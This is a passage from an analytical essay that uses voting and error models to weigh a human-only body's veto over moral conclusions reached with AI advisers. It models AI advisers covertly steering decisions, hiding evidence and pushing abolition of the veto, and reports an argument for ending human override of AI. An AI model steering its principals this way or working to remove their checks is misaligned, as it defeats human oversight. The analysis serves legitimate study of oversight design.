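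Two people who agree on all the approval rates can therefore still disagree about the veto because they assign different values to c. A permanent rule such as proposal B has a high c, since nobody could undo a mistake. Proposal A has a lower c because it lapses after ten years, which limits the harm of adopting it wrongly. A person who thinks the present treatment of animals or digital minds is a moral catastrophe will also assign a low c, because they see the loss of any good change as a disaster too.

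Equivalently, if G good and B harmful proposals reach the unassisted body, the veto is worth having when the body rejects harmful proposals more than G/(cB) times as often as good ones. With equal stakes, this threshold is about 11 without steering and just over 1 with it. The unassisted body in the example rejects harmful proposals 1.75 times as often as good ones, so the veto is worth having only with steering.

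A more reluctant body, of the kind Hamilton expected, might reject 20 per cent of harmful proposals and 5 per cent of good ones. The ratio of these rates is 4, and the veto breaks even at a 24 per cent chance of steering instead of 64 per cent. This makes it easier to justify, but under steering it stops only 9 harmful changes.

The example covers only steering that pushes harmful changes through, since a veto cannot correct steering towards the status quo.

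### When each body relies on the other

So far the approval rates have been fixed, but a body may judge differently if it knows that another body will check its work. Sah and Stiglitz also let the judges choose their standards. Each judge sees a project's value with a random error and accepts the project if the observed value exceeds a threshold. Judges in a hierarchy set lower thresholds than judges in a polyarchy because they know that someone else has checked or will check the project.

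Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher whose computer search finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages for finding side effects.

Lower standards of this kind can improve the joint result, but only if the later check is as good as the earlier judge believes. In the example without steering, the assisted body approves 20 per cent of harmful proposals. If it became careless because it expected the unassisted body to catch its mistakes, and approved more than two-thirds of harmful proposals, more harmful changes would pass with the veto than without it.

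The unassisted body can also rely too much on the assisted one. Suppose the assisted body approves a proposal and the unassisted body then judges it harmful. Without steering, 26.6 such proposals are good for every 4.2 that are harmful, so the proposal is 86 per cent likely to be good. If the unassisted body's members weigh both errors equally, they should approve it against their own judgement. With steering, the chance that it is good falls to 38 per cent, and they should reject it.

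If an unassisted body does not know whether there is steering, it should approve whenever it thinks the chance of steering is below 64 per cent. This equals the break-even figure because both depend on the same comparison of good changes lost with harmful ones stopped. A body that follows this rule and thinks steering unlikely approves everything, so its veto gives no protection if it is wrong about the steering. To guard against an unlikely danger, a veto holder must either regard harmful changes as much worse than lost good ones or vote on its own judgement even when the assisted body probably knows better.

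Adjustable standards can also reverse the earlier comparison between the two systems. With fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. But in one case that Sah and Stiglitz solve, with equal gains and losses and evenly spread errors, the polyarchy does better when most projects are bad. Its judges respond by becoming strict, and a good project that one of them rejects still gets a second chance.

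By analogy, letting either of two strict bodies approve a change might sometimes produce better moral decisions than requiring two lenient bodies to agree. But this arrangement would fail under steering, because the assisted body would not know it needed to be strict. In the table above, letting either body approve leads to 46.5 harmful changes under steering.

A veto also affects which proposals people write. Sah and Stiglitz note that an organisation that accepts fewer projects would have to pay inventors more for each accepted one to get the same effort from them. People who work on moral reforms may likewise be discouraged if fewer of their proposals are accepted. Hamilton stressed that deterrence can be a benefit, because legislators who expect opposition often hold back from measures they would otherwise have rushed into.

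### Many veto holders

The losses grow quickly when several people or bodies can each block a change. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) starts from the opposite situation, in which each of several people can carry out a project that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, and each estimates the project's value with an independent error. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, so harmful projects go ahead too often, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

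They add that the same problem arises in reverse when any one person can spoil a project. The most pessimistic person then decides, and good projects fail too often. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

In their model, if a good change has the value 1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single veto holder mistakes the change for a harmful one 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of N veto holders does so is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 29 per cent for two, about 50 per cent for four and 82 per cent for ten.

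If a change has the value −1, a single veto holder lets it through 16 per cent of the time, two let it through 2.5 per cent of the time, and four less than 0.1 per cent. After the first two or three, each extra independent veto holder stops hardly any more harmful changes of this size but still blocks many additional good ones. This is an argument for giving the unassisted body one veto rather than giving separate vetoes to its communities, regions or generations.

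Veto holders who know about the problem can correct for it. A single veto changes the outcome only if everyone else approves, so a veto holder should estimate how good the proposal is likely to be given their approval. Armstrong advises people who could each block a project to raise their estimates of its benefit.

In one numerical case, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when two people could each start a project, each should do so only if they estimate its value above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. By symmetry, two veto holders should each block a change only if they estimate its value below −0.54, and four only if they estimate it below −1. If these corrections are too difficult, the group can hold a majority vote, which follows the middle estimate instead of the most extreme one.

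These corrections are right when the others' approval is evidence that the proposal is good. But if the others approved because their advisers steered them, a lone objector who defers to them removes the only obstacle to the proposal.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that mavericks who defied their contemporaries caused much of what people now regard as progress. They reply that the curse may have offset an opposite fault, such as scholars' excessive deference to authority. Too many vetoes could likewise offset an assisted body that AI advisers had made too eager for change. However, the two faults might not be similar in size, and if the unassisted members already distrust the unfamiliar, the reversed curse makes the effect of that distrust worse.

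### Unanimity and the option to dissent

An unassisted body that must be unanimous to approve a proposal gives every member a veto. People often defend unanimity in criminal juries by arguing that it protects the innocent, even though it acquits more of the guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that unanimity can fail to protect the innocent when jurors vote strategically. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a strategic juror may infer that the others have seen strong evidence of guilt and vote to convict against their own impression. Unanimity can then produce high rates of both kinds of error, and the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury.

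*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) gives a three-member example from which the effect of a unanimity rule can be calculated. A reform is equally likely to be good or harmful, the members think passing a harmful reform is as bad as blocking a good one, and each has a private impression that is right two times in three. If everyone voted on their impressions, a unanimity rule would pass about 30 per cent of good reforms and 4 per cent of harmful ones.

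But a member's vote matters only if the other two have approved. For a member with a bad impression, that means two good impressions against one bad one, so the reform is probably good. Members with bad impressions therefore sometimes approve. Voting settles where they approve about 32 per cent of the time, because they then gain nothing by approving more or less often. The reform then passes 46 per cent of the time if it is good and 16 per cent if it is harmful. In a body of twelve, the same calculation gives 49 and 23 per cent, so the larger body approves harmful reforms more often.

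Bouton and colleagues propose letting members consent, dissent or veto. In the simplest version, a reform passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. A member with mild doubts can dissent, which counts against the reform without defeating it on its own, so members can vote according to their impressions. In the example, the reform passes 74 per cent of the time if it is good and 26 per cent if it is harmful.

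The decision is right 74 per cent of the time, the best that three such impressions allow, compared with 65 per cent under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues report that unanimity is right about 88 per cent of the time and their rule always is, apparently because they count the best achievable result as 100 per cent. Their rule does better only because it passes more good reforms, since it also passes more harmful ones. A society that fears harmful changes more can require more members to consent. If the members weigh the two errors alike, some quorum always lets them make the best use of what they know.

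The veto remains useful to a member with decisive evidence. In the model, a member always vetoes if their bad impression outweighs good impressions from all the others combined. Suppose there are seven members, and a good impression is twice as likely if the reform is good as if it is harmful. The bad impression must then be at least 64 times as likely if the reform is harmful as if it is good. A member who has seen a log proving that the assisted body's adviser hid evidence might meet this threshold. Under majority rule, six uninformed colleagues could outvote that member.

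Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) disputes the case against unanimity. Coughlan finds that if jurors can talk before voting, or if disagreement leads to a mistrial, they will vote sincerely under fairly general conditions and unanimity will produce the fewest errors. This is relevant to an unassisted body, whose members would certainly talk. Bouton and colleagues answer that members share everything they know only if their preferences are very similar, and that mistrials may require repeated votes on the same proposal. Members who disagree about whether digital minds matter at all would have a motive to withhold impressions that help the other side.

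Bouton and colleagues' result also assumes that members have individual vetoes. Their model includes members who prefer the status quo whatever the evidence, and one such member blocks every reform under either rule. If each of seven members has an independent 10 per cent chance of being one, there is a 52 per cent chance that the body cannot approve any reform. For an unassisted body with such members, majority rule without individual vetoes would block fewer good changes, but it would also ignore a lone member who has found proof of steering.

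### Errors with a common source

Most of these models assume that people err independently, which has a large effect on how well the unassisted body appears to judge. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the level of agreement a committee requires as a trade-off between accepting bad proposals and rejecting good ones. Suppose each of seven unassisted members, voting on their own impressions, approves 60 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of harmful ones, and the assisted body behaves as before. The last column of the table assumes equal stakes.

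| Votes needed to approve | Good proposals approved | Harmful proposals approved | Break-even chance of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 3% | under 0.1% | never worth having |
| 4 of 7 | 71% | 13% | 35% |
| 3 of 7 | 90% | 35% | 9% |

With four votes required, the body judges much better than any of its members. With three required, it still catches most harmful proposals and loses few good ones. Both results depend on the members' mistakes cancelling out. If all seven follow the same news and have the same blind spots, they vote as one person. Under any of the three rules they then approve 60 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of harmful ones, and the break-even chance returns to 64 per cent.

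Errors that the two bodies share matter even more. Hamilton argued for a second examination because bad motives or views are far less likely to affect every part of a government at once, on the same subject, than to affect each part in turn. AI advisers could make such simultaneous errors common. The unassisted members take part in the same AI-shaped public debate as everyone else, so a slant in the advisers can reach both bodies at the same time.

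Suppose that, when there is steering, the slant misleads the unassisted body about some of the harmful proposals it receives, and the body approves all of these but judges the rest as before. The number of good changes lost stays at 19, but the number of harmful changes stopped falls.

| Share of harmful proposals on which the slant misleads both bodies | Harmful changes stopped under steering | Break-even chance, equal stakes | Break-even chance, harm counts five times |
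|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.5 | 64% | 4% |
| 25% | 23.6 | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 15.8 | never worth having | 9% |
| 75% | 7.9 | never worth having | 22% |

If allowing a harmful change is as bad as losing a good one, the veto is no longer worthwhile once the slant misleads both bodies on about 40 per cent of harmful proposals, even if steering is certain. If allowing a harmful change is five times as bad, the veto can still be worthwhile when the bodies share three-quarters of these errors, although it then stops only 8 of the 45 harmful changes.

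A shared debate could also make the unassisted body more favourable to everything the assisted body approves, good or harmful. The unassisted body would then block fewer harmful changes and fewer good ones, in the same proportion. If this happens whether or not there is steering, the veto has less effect but the break-even chance does not change.

The unassisted body's general skill at recognising harmful proposals is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives. It might recognise nine out of ten harmful proposals and still miss most of those that misled the assisted body, because whatever made them persuasive also works on its members. Experiments on persuasion and on how people overrule machines would have to measure how often it rejects the harmful proposals that misled the assisted body.

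Shared error also makes it risky to let the assisted body override a veto. Hamilton wanted two-thirds of both houses to be able to override the president's veto, because he expected presidents to use such a veto more readily than an absolute one. He hoped that improper views would seldom govern so many legislators at once. But if every member of the assisted body relies on similar advisers, steering could move far more than two-thirds of them together. The override would then remove the veto's protection in the cases society created the veto for.

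People can also share an error without any help from AI. Hamilton wrote that a common interest can be contagious, as a common passion can. Proposal B would give an equal share of space to every person alive on a certain date, including the members of both bodies. Later generations and digital minds would have no seat in either body, so a second review by people who deliberate without AI would add little protection for them.

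## Models over time: retried proposals, irreversible choices and vetoes that cannot be removed

The error models counted each proposal once. In practice, the assisted body could resubmit a rejected proposal the next year, and a proposal that passes becomes the status quo for the next decision.

### Asking again

The unassisted body in the earlier invented example approves 60 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of harmful ones. If the assisted body can resubmit whatever fails, and each vote is independent of the last, a proposal with approval chance a passes within n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n.

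| Attempts allowed | Good proposals that pass | Harmful proposals that pass | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 84% | 51% | 33 |
| 3 | 94% | 66% | 28 |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 16 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 3 |

Out of 100 good and 100 harmful proposals, the second attempt lets through 24 more good ones and 21 more harmful ones. The third adds about 10 good and 15 harmful. If the two kinds are equally common and matter equally, one retry helps slightly and further retries do net harm. If a harmful change does even 1.2 times as much harm as a good one does good, the society should allow no retries.

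These figures assume that the members decide afresh each time. If their view of each proposal never changes, they reject the same 70 harmful and 40 good proposals however often they vote. A veto therefore tends to let retried proposals through eventually when its holder's judgement varies, and to keep blocking them when it does not. Many bodies would fall between these two cases. Suppose the members always reject half of the harmful proposals and reject the other half 40 per cent of the time. They stop 70 per cent on a first vote, but 49 per cent have passed after five attempts, so a body's record on first votes does not show how much it will let through in the end.

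This complicates the test for telling protection from freezing, which was whether rejected good proposals pass within a few years. A fickle body meets that test easily, but it also passes harmful proposals it once rejected. The protection view holds only if second votes differ from first ones for a reason, such as a better explanation that helps good proposals and not bad ones. However, each rejection also shows the assisted body's advisers which arguments failed, and steered advisers could use that to improve the case for a harmful proposal.

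The assisted body might bring a new proposal instead of the old one. Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, cites Compte and Jehiel's finding that when groups search this way, stricter majority requirements select better proposals but take longer. Kwiek finds in *Conclave* that when a committee votes repeatedly on the same two options until one wins a supermajority, and delay harms its members, power passes from the median voter to more extreme ones. An unassisted body that had to keep voting until five of its seven members agreed might therefore end up following its most stubborn members.

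### Deciding now or later

People can reconsider a proposal they refused, but they may be unable to undo one they approved. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in a classic 1974 paper on developing natural land that nobody could later restore.

Proposal A, the ten-year protection for digital minds, and proposal B, the permanent division of space, differ in option value. In an invented example, each has a 60 per cent chance of being good. A good change is worth 10 units a decade for ten decades, and a harmful one does 10 units of harm a decade. After the first decade, everyone knows whether the change is good or harmful.

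Adopting B now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Refusing it now, and adopting it a decade later only if it proves good, is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. The unassisted body should therefore refuse B, although B is more likely good than harmful. Adopting A now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, because A lapses after one decade if it is harmful. Refusing A for a decade is worth 54 if people learn its effects anyway. If they can learn its effects only by trying it, they face the same choice a decade later with nine decades left, which is worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 10 = 50.

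People gain from waiting only through what they learn in the meantime. If they learn nothing about B in ten years and then adopt it at the same odds, they get 18 instead of 20. They also gain little if the new evidence comes from the advisers who were already steering them.

The argument for waiting can fail when waiting is irreversible. If no treaty protects the resources of space, someone may seize them while the unassisted body waits for better evidence. Let x be the chance of a seizure during the decade, and suppose it would be as bad as a harmful rule for the remaining nine decades. Waiting is then worth 54 − 144x, which is less than the 20 from adopting B at once if x exceeds about 24 per cent. If a seizure only deprived people of the chance of a good rule, x would have to exceed 63 per cent.

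Harm can also build up while a decision can still be reversed. A body that vetoes proposal A can approve it ten years later, but nobody can undo what owners did to digital minds in the meantime.

### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's status quo

Adopting A looked attractive because a harmful law would lapse. Without the expiry clause, both bodies would have to agree to repeal it, and people who expect repeal to be difficult may not agree to the law at all.

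*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) illustrates this with budgets. In a recession, fiscal conservatives and liberals may both want more public spending. The conservatives may still refuse it, because they expect the liberals to veto a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. In a boom, the liberals may refuse cuts because they expect the conservatives to veto a return to higher spending in the next recession.

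In the model, two players choose repeatedly between policies L and R. Their preferences change as circumstances do, both must agree to a change, and the last decision stays in force until they agree on another. A player whose current preference for R is θ gets θ under R and −θ under L. If only the present mattered, she would vote for R whenever θ was above 0. Because today's choice becomes tomorrow's default, she votes for R only when θ exceeds the cutoff

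c = (δ/2)(V(L) − V(R)),

where V(L) and V(R) are the future payoffs she expects if L or R is the default next time, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives the next period relative to this one.

The default matters only when the players disagree, so each player defends the policy she tends to want at those times. Even if two players both prefer R on average, the one who likes R less may defend L. In one numerical case the players' preferences conflict 34 per cent of the time, but their votes conflict 77 per cent of the time by the draft's estimate, and about 86 per cent when its equations are solved until the answer settles. Expecting disagreement makes the default more valuable, so each player's vote becomes more biased, which produces more disagreement.

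Patience strengthens the effect. In the published version, *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) found that players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough. This is awkward for a long reflection because its participants are supposed to care about the distant future. An unassisted body might agree that a certain kind of digital mind urgently needs protection for two years, but still vote against the protection because it doubts that the assisted body would ever agree to end it.

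Requiring more approvals makes gridlock worse because more players have to agree, and because each player is less willing to give up the default they prefer when agreement is rarer. The problem disappears under simple majority rule, since the same median voter can make a change and later undo it.

An attempt to favour good changes can backfire. In another of the 2011 draft's examples, a society of three needs two votes to adopt R but all three to abandon it. Suppose R is the protection of digital minds. With simple majority rule in both directions, the society goes without protection 69 per cent of the time in the long run. Requiring all three votes to abandon protection would cut this to 55 per cent if members voted on their current preferences. But members look ahead, and the one whose vote decides adoption almost never agrees to something so hard to withdraw, so the figure rises to 99.96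 per cent. Change in either direction becomes very rare, so a society that began with protection would keep it for about 750 rounds of voting on average.

An automatic expiry clause largely removes the players' motive to vote against their present preferences to protect a future default, because the law returns to a fixed default whatever they decide today. Dziuda and Loeper give the example of British income tax, which lapses unless parliament renews it every year. Whoever chooses the default also decides which side has to win every renewal. Dziuda and Loeper prove that some default, adjusted to circumstances, always does at least as well as letting each decision become the next default, but a badly chosen one can do worse. They also expect players to fight over the clause itself if they may decide each time whether to attach one.

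### Learning by trying

An expiring law lets people learn from experience, but a group that shares control may make too little use of that opportunity. In Strulovici's model, a group chooses at each moment between a safe policy that gives everyone a payoff of s and a reform that gives some people an average payoff of g and others nothing. Each person has a chance p of benefiting from the reform and can find out whether they do only while it is in force.

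Someone deciding alone would try the reform whenever p exceeds

μs/(μg + g − s),

where μ is the rate at which people discount the future, divided by the rate at which those who benefit discover it. With s = 1, g = 10 and μ = 0.1, that person tries the reform if p is above 1 per cent. Someone who ignored the value of learning would want 10 per cent. A group deciding by majority sets its threshold between these figures, and in a very large group it approaches 10 per cent, as if learning were worth nothing.

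Strulovici identifies two risks that discourage members from trying the reform. In the loser trap, people who turn out to benefit form a majority and impose the reform on the rest permanently. In winner frustration, a member discovers that the reform suits her just before the others abandon it. The loser trap remains even when learning is instant. By Strulovici's formula, if the reform is worth twice the status quo to those who benefit, a majority-rule group of 101 refuses to try it when p is below 49 per cent, although one trial would immediately show each member whether they benefit. A planner maximising total benefit would always run that trial.

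Requiring unanimity to continue the reform would remove the loser trap but make winner frustration as severe as possible, because the reform would survive only if everyone benefited. The effect of the unassisted veto depends on whether the reform has an expiry clause. Without one, the unassisted body's consent is final, so the body risks the trap. With one, the body can end the reform at the next renewal, which makes it safer to agree to a trial but gives people who benefit less reason to expect the reform to last.

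Strulovici's remedy is a voting threshold that rises over time on a schedule fixed at the start. If the reform is worth keeping, more people should discover over time that it suits them. An ordinary veto instead sets the hardest test at the beginning, when people know least. To illustrate with invented figures, proposal A could need approval from a third of the unassisted body for its first ten years, half for the first renewal and two-thirds for the next.

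The model has limits as a guide to moral reform. In it, groups always experiment too little when people learn only through good news, but may experiment too little or too much when bad news also arrives. Voters also learn only whether the reform suits them. An owner of digital minds quickly learns what she loses by protecting them, while the minds that benefit have no vote. People also may not behave as the model predicts. The laboratory study *Collective experimentation* found that groups using simple majority rule did better than groups using the theoretically optimal rule.

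### Where the process comes to rest

*Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players* (Anesi and Duggan, 2015) studies players who repeatedly choose among a finite number of alternatives. In each round a randomly chosen player makes a proposal, the others vote, and the result becomes the next status quo. Without a veto player, the decisions may never settle. In the paper's example, three players under majority rule move from x to y, from y to z and from z back to x, with a two-thirds chance of moving in each round.

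If at least one player has a veto, the process always settles on an outcome eventually. If the players are also patient and a veto player sometimes makes proposals, each starting point leads to a single final outcome, though the route can vary. Different starting points can lead to different outcomes. Once the unassisted body had a veto, the conclusions the two bodies settled on could therefore depend on the arrangement in force when reflection began.

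The final outcome need not have wide support. In another example, two of four players have vetoes, and a proposal also needs the vote of at least one of the other two. Both players without vetoes like x best, and together they could keep it. But each fears an alternative that the veto players and the other non-veto player would pass if they got the chance. To avoid it, both vote for y, the veto players' favourite, and the group stays there.

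Anesi and Duggan assume that preferences never change, so their result shows only that a veto ends the changes caused by bargaining. If people keep learning, the resting point can shift, so it amounts to value lock-in only if something also fixes their preferences.

### Commitment and adaptability

A society might accept some rigidity to make its commitments reliable. If people know that the assisted body could withdraw the protection of digital minds next year, they will not make plans that depend on it. Tsebelis treats a high level of commitment as another name for an inability to respond to events. On this view, adding veto players increases commitment and reduces adaptability.

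Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, argue that the trade-off between stability and adaptability can disappear once the players consider the future. They call a policy adaptable if it responds properly to economic shocks, and stable if it does not change for other reasons. A country can then have both. They cite Chile, whose policies they judge more credible than Argentina's and quicker to adjust, and they find no negative relation between stability and adaptability across countries.

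One of their models has two periods, and players in the first can make a policy very hard to change in the second, for example by putting it in a constitution or a treaty with heavy exit penalties. Players who expect to be out of power in the second period have good reason to do this. When more players hold vetoes, each is more likely to have one in the second period too, so they have less need to constrain their successors. In their other model the game never ends, so players can agree to adjust policy when a shock hurts them all and otherwise leave it alone. Having more veto players can make breaking that agreement less tempting.

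If this carries over, an unassisted body that expects to keep its veto can risk approving temporary measures. Members who expect to lose it in ten years have a motive to insist on permanent safeguards before then. But Tommasi and colleagues assume shocks that everyone gains from responding to, such as very high inflation. The owners of digital minds may gain nothing from a moral reform, even if they deal with its supporters repeatedly.

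The voting threshold inside a body offers another way to combine the two properties. *Supermajority voting rules* (2002) models a committee whose members will later be tempted to abandon a policy they now think best. A well-chosen supermajority requirement favours the status quo enough to restrain them but still lets them respond to unexpected events. An unassisted body worried that AI advisers would gradually wear down its members might want such a rule, but it would have to choose the threshold before that began.

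### Repealing the veto itself

Whether the unassisted body can rely on its veto depends on who may abolish it. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under the same rule. A rule that requires s votes for a change is self-stable if no alternative rule has s voters who prefer it. When choosing a rule, each voter knows only how likely they are to want change on future proposals.

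In one example, six of ten voters almost always want change and four almost never do. The six want a change to require four votes, and the four want it to require eight. Majority rule, which requires six votes, does not last because the six can lower the threshold to four. Thresholds of seven and eight survive because six votes cannot change them. A society that begins with a threshold of eight therefore keeps it, though most of its members want a lower one.

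Support for a high threshold comes from people who are more cautious than other voters. If all voters are equally cautious, they all prefer simple majority rule, even if they rarely want change, because each expects to be in the majority more often than not. If members of the unassisted body are warier of change than members of the assisted body, they will want to keep the veto and the assisted body will want to remove it.

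Constitutions often protect their voting rules by requiring more votes to amend them. Barbera and Jackson describe an exception in California, where school bond measures needed two-thirds of the votes but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, a proposition to lower the threshold to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent. An unassisted veto that the assisted body could repeal alone would be just as fragile, because steered advisers could first recommend abolishing it and then recommend their harmful proposals.

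Requiring the unassisted body's consent to its own abolition is the obvious safeguard, but the body might never consent. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) finds that when people want only to maximise their own power, every stable voting rule has at least one veto player. The United Nations Charter is a familiar case, because all five permanent members of the Security Council must consent to any amendment, including one that would remove their vetoes. According to the same paper, changes to constitutional voting rules usually come from outside the constitution, through uprisings and wars.

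Members who don't care about power could still have reason to refuse to abolish the veto. They can reconsider a refusal at any time, but once the veto is gone, they cannot restore it without the assisted body's agreement. The reason for saying "no" to proposal B is therefore also a reason to keep the veto, even when members suspect that it now blocks more good changes than harmful ones.

Making the veto expire leaves open who decides whether to renew it. If both bodies must agree to renewal, the assisted body can end the veto by refusing, and if the unassisted body decides alone, it can renew the veto forever. Society could instead draw a jury by lot for that one vote and dissolve the jury afterwards. The jurors would have no office to protect, but they would still have to judge, without AI advisers of their own, whether the assisted body's advisers were trustworthy.

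## Arguments for and against a human veto over AI moral conclusions

The error models left the reliability of the advisers unspecified. Writers on advanced AI have argued about how reliable such advisers could be, and about whether people should keep a veto regardless. Two of them discussed such a veto long before any AI could give moral advice worth considering.

### The Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for the first superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, and act where those predicted wishes agree. It would need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to steer the future towards a particular ideal.

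Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if this procedure worked as designed and harmed people anyway. One safeguard he considered was a Last Judge, whom the programmers would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and return one bit, either letting the AI proceed or stopping it. If the judge approved, the AI would run irrevocably, and nobody would have a special role. Yudkowsky was not certain that a safe design would need a judge, and he thought it would be hard to set one up safely.

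He allows only refusal ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"), mainly because of concerns about power. He argues that programmers who adjust the outcome until they like it have taken over the world, even if they mean well. But anyone may decline to take part in a project, so stopping it imposes nobody's vision on the rest of humanity.

This distinction weakens if a refusal leads to another attempt, because someone who can reject one outcome after another is in effect choosing among them. Yudkowsky therefore suggests allowing about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He warns against going through sixteen, which would be 4 bits. If one outcome in ten happened to suit the judge's private tastes (an invented figure), the chance of meeting at least one would be 27 per cent in three attempts and 81 per cent in sixteen.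 An unassisted body that may reject any number of proposals on the same question has a similar power to choose, as long as the assisted body keeps sending different ones.

Yudkowsky also considers refusal safe because, until the launch, the programmers can always say no and leave humanity no worse off than before. But he expected careless projects to build an AI that would kill everyone, so stopping a good AI would have left people exposed to bad ones. He concedes that it might be better to go beyond three attempts than to give up and let humanity perish.

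A human veto is also limited by the judge's moral views. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, so a judge's horror is poor evidence that an outcome is bad.

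Yudkowsky gives one example of a future in which each infant follows its own predicted wishes and never grows into an ordinary person. A human judge sees weeping parents, reads wise justifications in moral philosophy, and has to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky admits he would get some such questions wrong.

The Last Judge votes on one outcome and then has no further power. A mistaken approval is permanent, but the judge cannot obstruct later generations. The unassisted body, however, can keep refusing for as long as it exists, so Yudkowsky's question about the past applies to it more strongly every year that its members' views stay the same.

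*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* examines a veto held by an idealised person, whom a computer constructs by predicting what a real person would think with more knowledge. The essay warns that the off switch might fail through a technical fault or that reckless people might remove it. Careful people might also disable it after it had stopped the project several times, because they suspected a malfunction and feared that a rival would launch something worse. A human group that judges without AI help faces this last danger too, because society will be most tempted to abolish its veto after a run of refusals, whether or not they were right.

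The essay compares the judge to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sensible driver but dangerous to one who thinks it protects against everything. It also describes a version of the shared-error problem, in which the method that constructs the idealised judge may rest on the same mistaken assumption as the AI's goals, leaving the judge unable to see what is wrong with them. Requiring the judge to approve of the method makes this worse, because it favours judges who overlook the mistake. Using AI to train the members of an unassisted body would carry the same risk.

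### Ratification

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that giving a superintelligence a fixed moral code would make today's mistakes permanent. Bostrom notes that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work of choosing values to the superintelligence itself. Under his principle of epistemic deference, we should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are probably more accurate than ours on most topics.

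Bostrom also considers ratification, in which people review what an AI will do before it acts. *Superintelligence 25*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, describes how an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, would tell people what a more independent AI was going to do. According to the companion notes *Superintelligence 15*, the independent AI might also describe its own plans in advance.

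Such a preview could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also make the project's sponsors less willing to defer to the AI. Bostrom's account of how people might come to agree to Yudkowsky's proposal helps explain why. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist would reject each other's ideal society, and perhaps any compromise. Yet both could accept that the AI should follow humanity's better-informed wishes, because each expects those wishes to match their own. If a preview showed them the result, at least one would be disappointed.

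*Superintelligence 25* argues that the possibility of sponsors demanding a larger share is trivial compared with a substantial chance that an AI will destroy the world, so it doesn't justify giving up an effective check. The notes suggest replacing some of the lost uncertainty with deliberate randomness.

The disagreement is relevant to what a body with an unassisted veto should vote on. Members voting on each conclusion would know whom it will hurt, and those who stand to lose would have a reason to refuse. Voting on a procedure instead, such as the rules for a moral inquiry, would block fewer good changes because members would not yet know whom its conclusions will hurt. But the body would have to approve the procedure without seeing the harmful conclusion it might produce.

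A more serious objection in the notes is that review may not work at all. If an AI has failed to learn some subtle part of people's values, it probably cannot tell which parts of its plan they would dislike, so its preview may leave those parts out. Review helps only if the AI misunderstands people in some respects but still knows where the misunderstandings matter. Review also takes a lot of human labour for each AI. A team could review one system before its launch, but people could hardly supervise trillions of agents that think faster and better than they do.

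Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later added a condition to Yudkowsky's proposal, recommending it only for someone extremely confident of being able to align an AI with complicated goals. Anyone who was justifiably that confident would have less need of a judge with a veto.

### The case for handing decisions to AI

In the June 2026 guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually give up their power to overrule AI systems on most high-stakes questions. The systems would first have to be aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and willing to revise their values, and to have proved themselves on smaller tasks such as running a company. Once they decide better than people do, he argues, a human veto makes the decisions worse. He compares it to giving a beginner a veto over the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

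If the adviser is as reliable as Carlsen, the error models support him. Suppose 99 good proposals reach the unassisted body for every harmful one, and a harmful change does as much harm as a good one does good. For its veto to do more good than harm, the body must reject harmful proposals at more than 99 times the rate of good ones. If it rejects 70 per cent of the harmful ones, it must reject no more than about 0.7 per cent of the good ones. Even if a harmful change is five times as bad, the limit is about 3.5 per cent, and people are unlikely to stay under that on unfamiliar moral questions.

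But we know how good Carlsen is because chess games have results that everybody accepts, and moral advice has no such record. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems do philosophy better than the best people, and designing benchmarks for philosophy. These methods could test how well a system argues, but not easily whether its conclusions are true. Success in running a company is easier to measure, but it is better evidence of competence than of moral judgement.

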